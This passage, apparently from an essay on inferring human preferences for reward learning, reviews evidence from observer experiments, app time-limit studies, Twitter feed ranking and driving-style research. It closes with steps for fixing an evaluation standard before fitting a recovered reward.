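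Choosing between these standards requires a judgement, because no amount of behavioural data can show which one to use. Bernheim and Rangel ask researchers to state such judgements explicitly and, where possible, justify them by objective criteria.

### Asking other people

One way to test an inferred preference is to ask whether other people would infer the same thing. Evans and colleagues did this in three experiments, showing participants drawings of walks to lunch like Alice's and Beth's.

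| Participants | What they saw | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, in two groups | One of the two walks, after two direct trips to the café | Scored four explanations from 1 to 3 | Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice's walk, avoiding temptation for Beth's |
| 31 for Alice's walk, 40 for Beth's | One walk, with no earlier trips | Wrote their own explanations | False beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common than time inconsistency |
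| 50 | Two trips to a donut shop and one to the café | Said which food the walker preferred | 54% said the café; the model's probability was 0.59 |

In the experiment with 120 people, the alternatives to temptation were that the walker wanted variety or simply preferred something, such as donuts or a long walk. The two earlier trips had already suggested that the walker liked the café. The experiment therefore shows that people recognise temptation when they already have a good idea of what someone wants, which is easier than working out what someone wants from their behaviour.

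The written explanations were a harder test, because participants had to guess what the walker knew. One participant suggested that the walker had set out for a noodle shop and found it closed. Evans and colleagues sorted the explanations into categories and defined each category in terms of the model. For instance, "Doesn't know the nearer donut shop is open" meant that the walker thought there was less than a 15% chance that the shop was open. For both walks, the participants and the model had the same top three explanations.

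The third experiment comes closest to testing a recovered reward, but the match between 54% and 0.59 is weaker evidence than it looks. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 points for the human figure, but if each of the 50 people gave one answer, 7 points is the standard error and the 95% range runs from about 40% to 68%. Also, 54% is the share of people who named the café, while 0.59 is the probability the model gave it. If every participant had shared the model's belief and named the likelier food, all 50 would have said the café.

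Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the model reproduces how observers interpret behaviour. The walker was invented, so no real person's taste in lunch could show whether the observers were right. Observers can also share a mistake. Liu and colleagues found that people expect others to choose more sensibly than they actually do. Evans and colleagues named developing a different standard as one of two priorities for further work.

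### Limits people set on themselves

The choices people make in advance are better evidence of what they want, especially when those choices have consequences. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts and recorded their phone use with an app. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants had described as especially tempting.

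Allcott and colleagues let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit on the spot. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and were still using them in the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, the group with the feature used the apps 22 minutes less a day than people without it, a reduction of 16%. The average participant would have given up $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks. Demand for commitment was much weaker in the study by Augenblick and colleagues, where only 9% of people gave up 25 cents to commit to a plan for tedious tasks.

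A separate random draw decided who would receive $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes less a day while the payments lasted. They still used them 19 minutes less a day in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, so some of their earlier use had evidently been habit.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model in which using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. The model predicts that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less a day. A method that treated every minute as equally wanted would count those 48 minutes toward its estimate of how much people value the apps.

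The 22-minute figure comes directly from the experiment, but the 48-minute figure depends on the model, including its assumptions about how habits fade. The participants were volunteers recruited through an advert, and the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched the screen time they called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. Some people may also have named an ideal because it sounded respectable.

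People can accept a commitment for reasons other than temptation, such as carelessness or a wish to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues think these reasons are less likely in their study, because people kept their limits for weeks and those who used them more also reported more trouble with self-control. The opposite error, assuming that someone who refuses limits is happy with her behavior, is harder to rule out, because people who don't foresee their self-control problems see no need for limits. People without the limit feature underestimated their future use by about 4%.

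In the surveys, people with limits and people with payments were both less likely to report using their phones for longer than intended or losing sleep over them. These answers are the experiment's closest measure of regret, though a person may also stay longer than intended because a video turned out to be good. The people with payments scored higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The treatments clearly helped when judged by what people wanted in advance, but the evidence that people felt better afterwards is more mixed.

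### What people click on and what they say they want

Twitter's feed in 2023 relied on an inference much like IRL's. Its ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting a tweet or spending two minutes on it, and showed people the tweets they were likely to engage with. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people wanted the tweets the program chose.

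The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed, using a browser extension, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

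| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Readers liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, readers would rate a random ranked tweet above a random recent one about 52 times in 100, but only about 45 times in 100 for political tweets. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to whether readers wanted its political content.

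Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, but the hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This might be bad for public debate, but it doesn't show that the ratings misrepresent what readers want, because people can want one-sided content on reflection as well as on impulse.

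The survey has its own weaknesses. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they answered questions about some twenty tweets in a row. Some questions were about anger and political hostility, which may have made people less willing to say they wanted more of either. The comparison with recent tweets also probably understates the program's influence, because people tend to follow accounts it has already shown them.

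Stated interests can be incomplete even when people answer honestly. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news topics that 698 readers said interested them with the topics they clicked on. A reader's most-clicked topic was on her own list 77% of the time, and on a randomly assigned reader's list 62% of the time. On average, only 23% of the topics in either her list or her most-clicked topics appeared in both. A mismatch doesn't show that the clicks are misleading, because a reader who ticks "science" and "sport" may still enjoy an article about cooking. Clicks are also limited by what the site showed.

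In other cases, what people report agrees with how they behave. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a platform that asked people whether they were satisfied with a video. Those who said no had engaged with it significantly less than they usually did with videos, and those who said yes had engaged more. But such answers are very scarce, and the people who give them may not be typical.

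People also seem to know a good deal about what they will like. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that users of the film site MovieLens predicted their own ratings of films better than recommender systems did. It also cites earlier work in which people who were shown a predicted rating moved their own rating towards it. So a researcher who shows people a recommendation's score before asking whether they approve of it will probably get too much approval.

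Some researchers look for better evidence in the behaviour itself. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) assumes, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did, that people start watching deliberately but continue on impulse. If that is right, whether someone visits is better evidence of what they want than how long they stay. But Allcott and colleagues' payments reduced use for weeks after they ended, which suggests that people often open these apps out of habit too.

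A recovered reward can also describe the demonstrator accurately and still be the wrong one for the machine. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people preferred a self-driving car to drive considerably more defensively than they themselves drove. They liked the style they believed was their own, but they drove more aggressively than that. A car that used a perfect model of their driving would have driven in a way they liked less. Asking these people in advance whether the car should drive as they do wouldn't have helped, because they were mistaken about how they drove.

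### Fixing the standard before fitting the reward

The standards can disagree, so a researcher who chooses one after seeing the results can make almost any recovered reward look good. The steps below, illustrated with a gym's reminder app, would prevent that.

1. Decide whose interests count. Benthall and Shekman put this question, along with the setting in which the system will be used, before any technical design. Here it is the member's interests that count, even if the gym earns more from members who stay at home.

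2. Write down the standard and its date. It might be "what she chooses on Sunday for Tuesday, unless she has learned something new since, such as that she is ill". Say in advance what the app should do if the standard gives no answer.

3. Choose test cases in which the standards disagree. In the earlier example, these are workouts that cost between 15 and 60. An easy workout that costs 5 is worthwhile by every standard, so getting it right proves little.

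4. Collect the evidence on wants separately from the behaviour used for fitting. Ask for a choice in advance and another on the day, with a real chance that either will count, and ask for a judgement a few weeks later. Include people who went home, and tell them what the workout would have involved. If there are several options, ask people to divide a fixed budget among them, because yes-or-no answers don't force them to choose. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) used a similar method, in which young adults allocated coins to different kinds of news source.

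5. Fit the reward, then check separately whether it matches the behaviour and whether the person endorses it. *CLEAR* (2026) does this in a recommender that describes users' interests in words. It looks for past activity that supports each description, and users can review the description themselves. For the gym app, the member should compare the reward's suggestions with those of a simple rival, such as "do what you usually do", without knowing which is which or seeing any predicted score.

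6. Report the result under every standard, but judge success by the one chosen at the start. If the app's suggestions match what she chose on Sunday no more often than the simple rival's do, the reward has failed the test, however well it predicts that she will go home on Tuesday.
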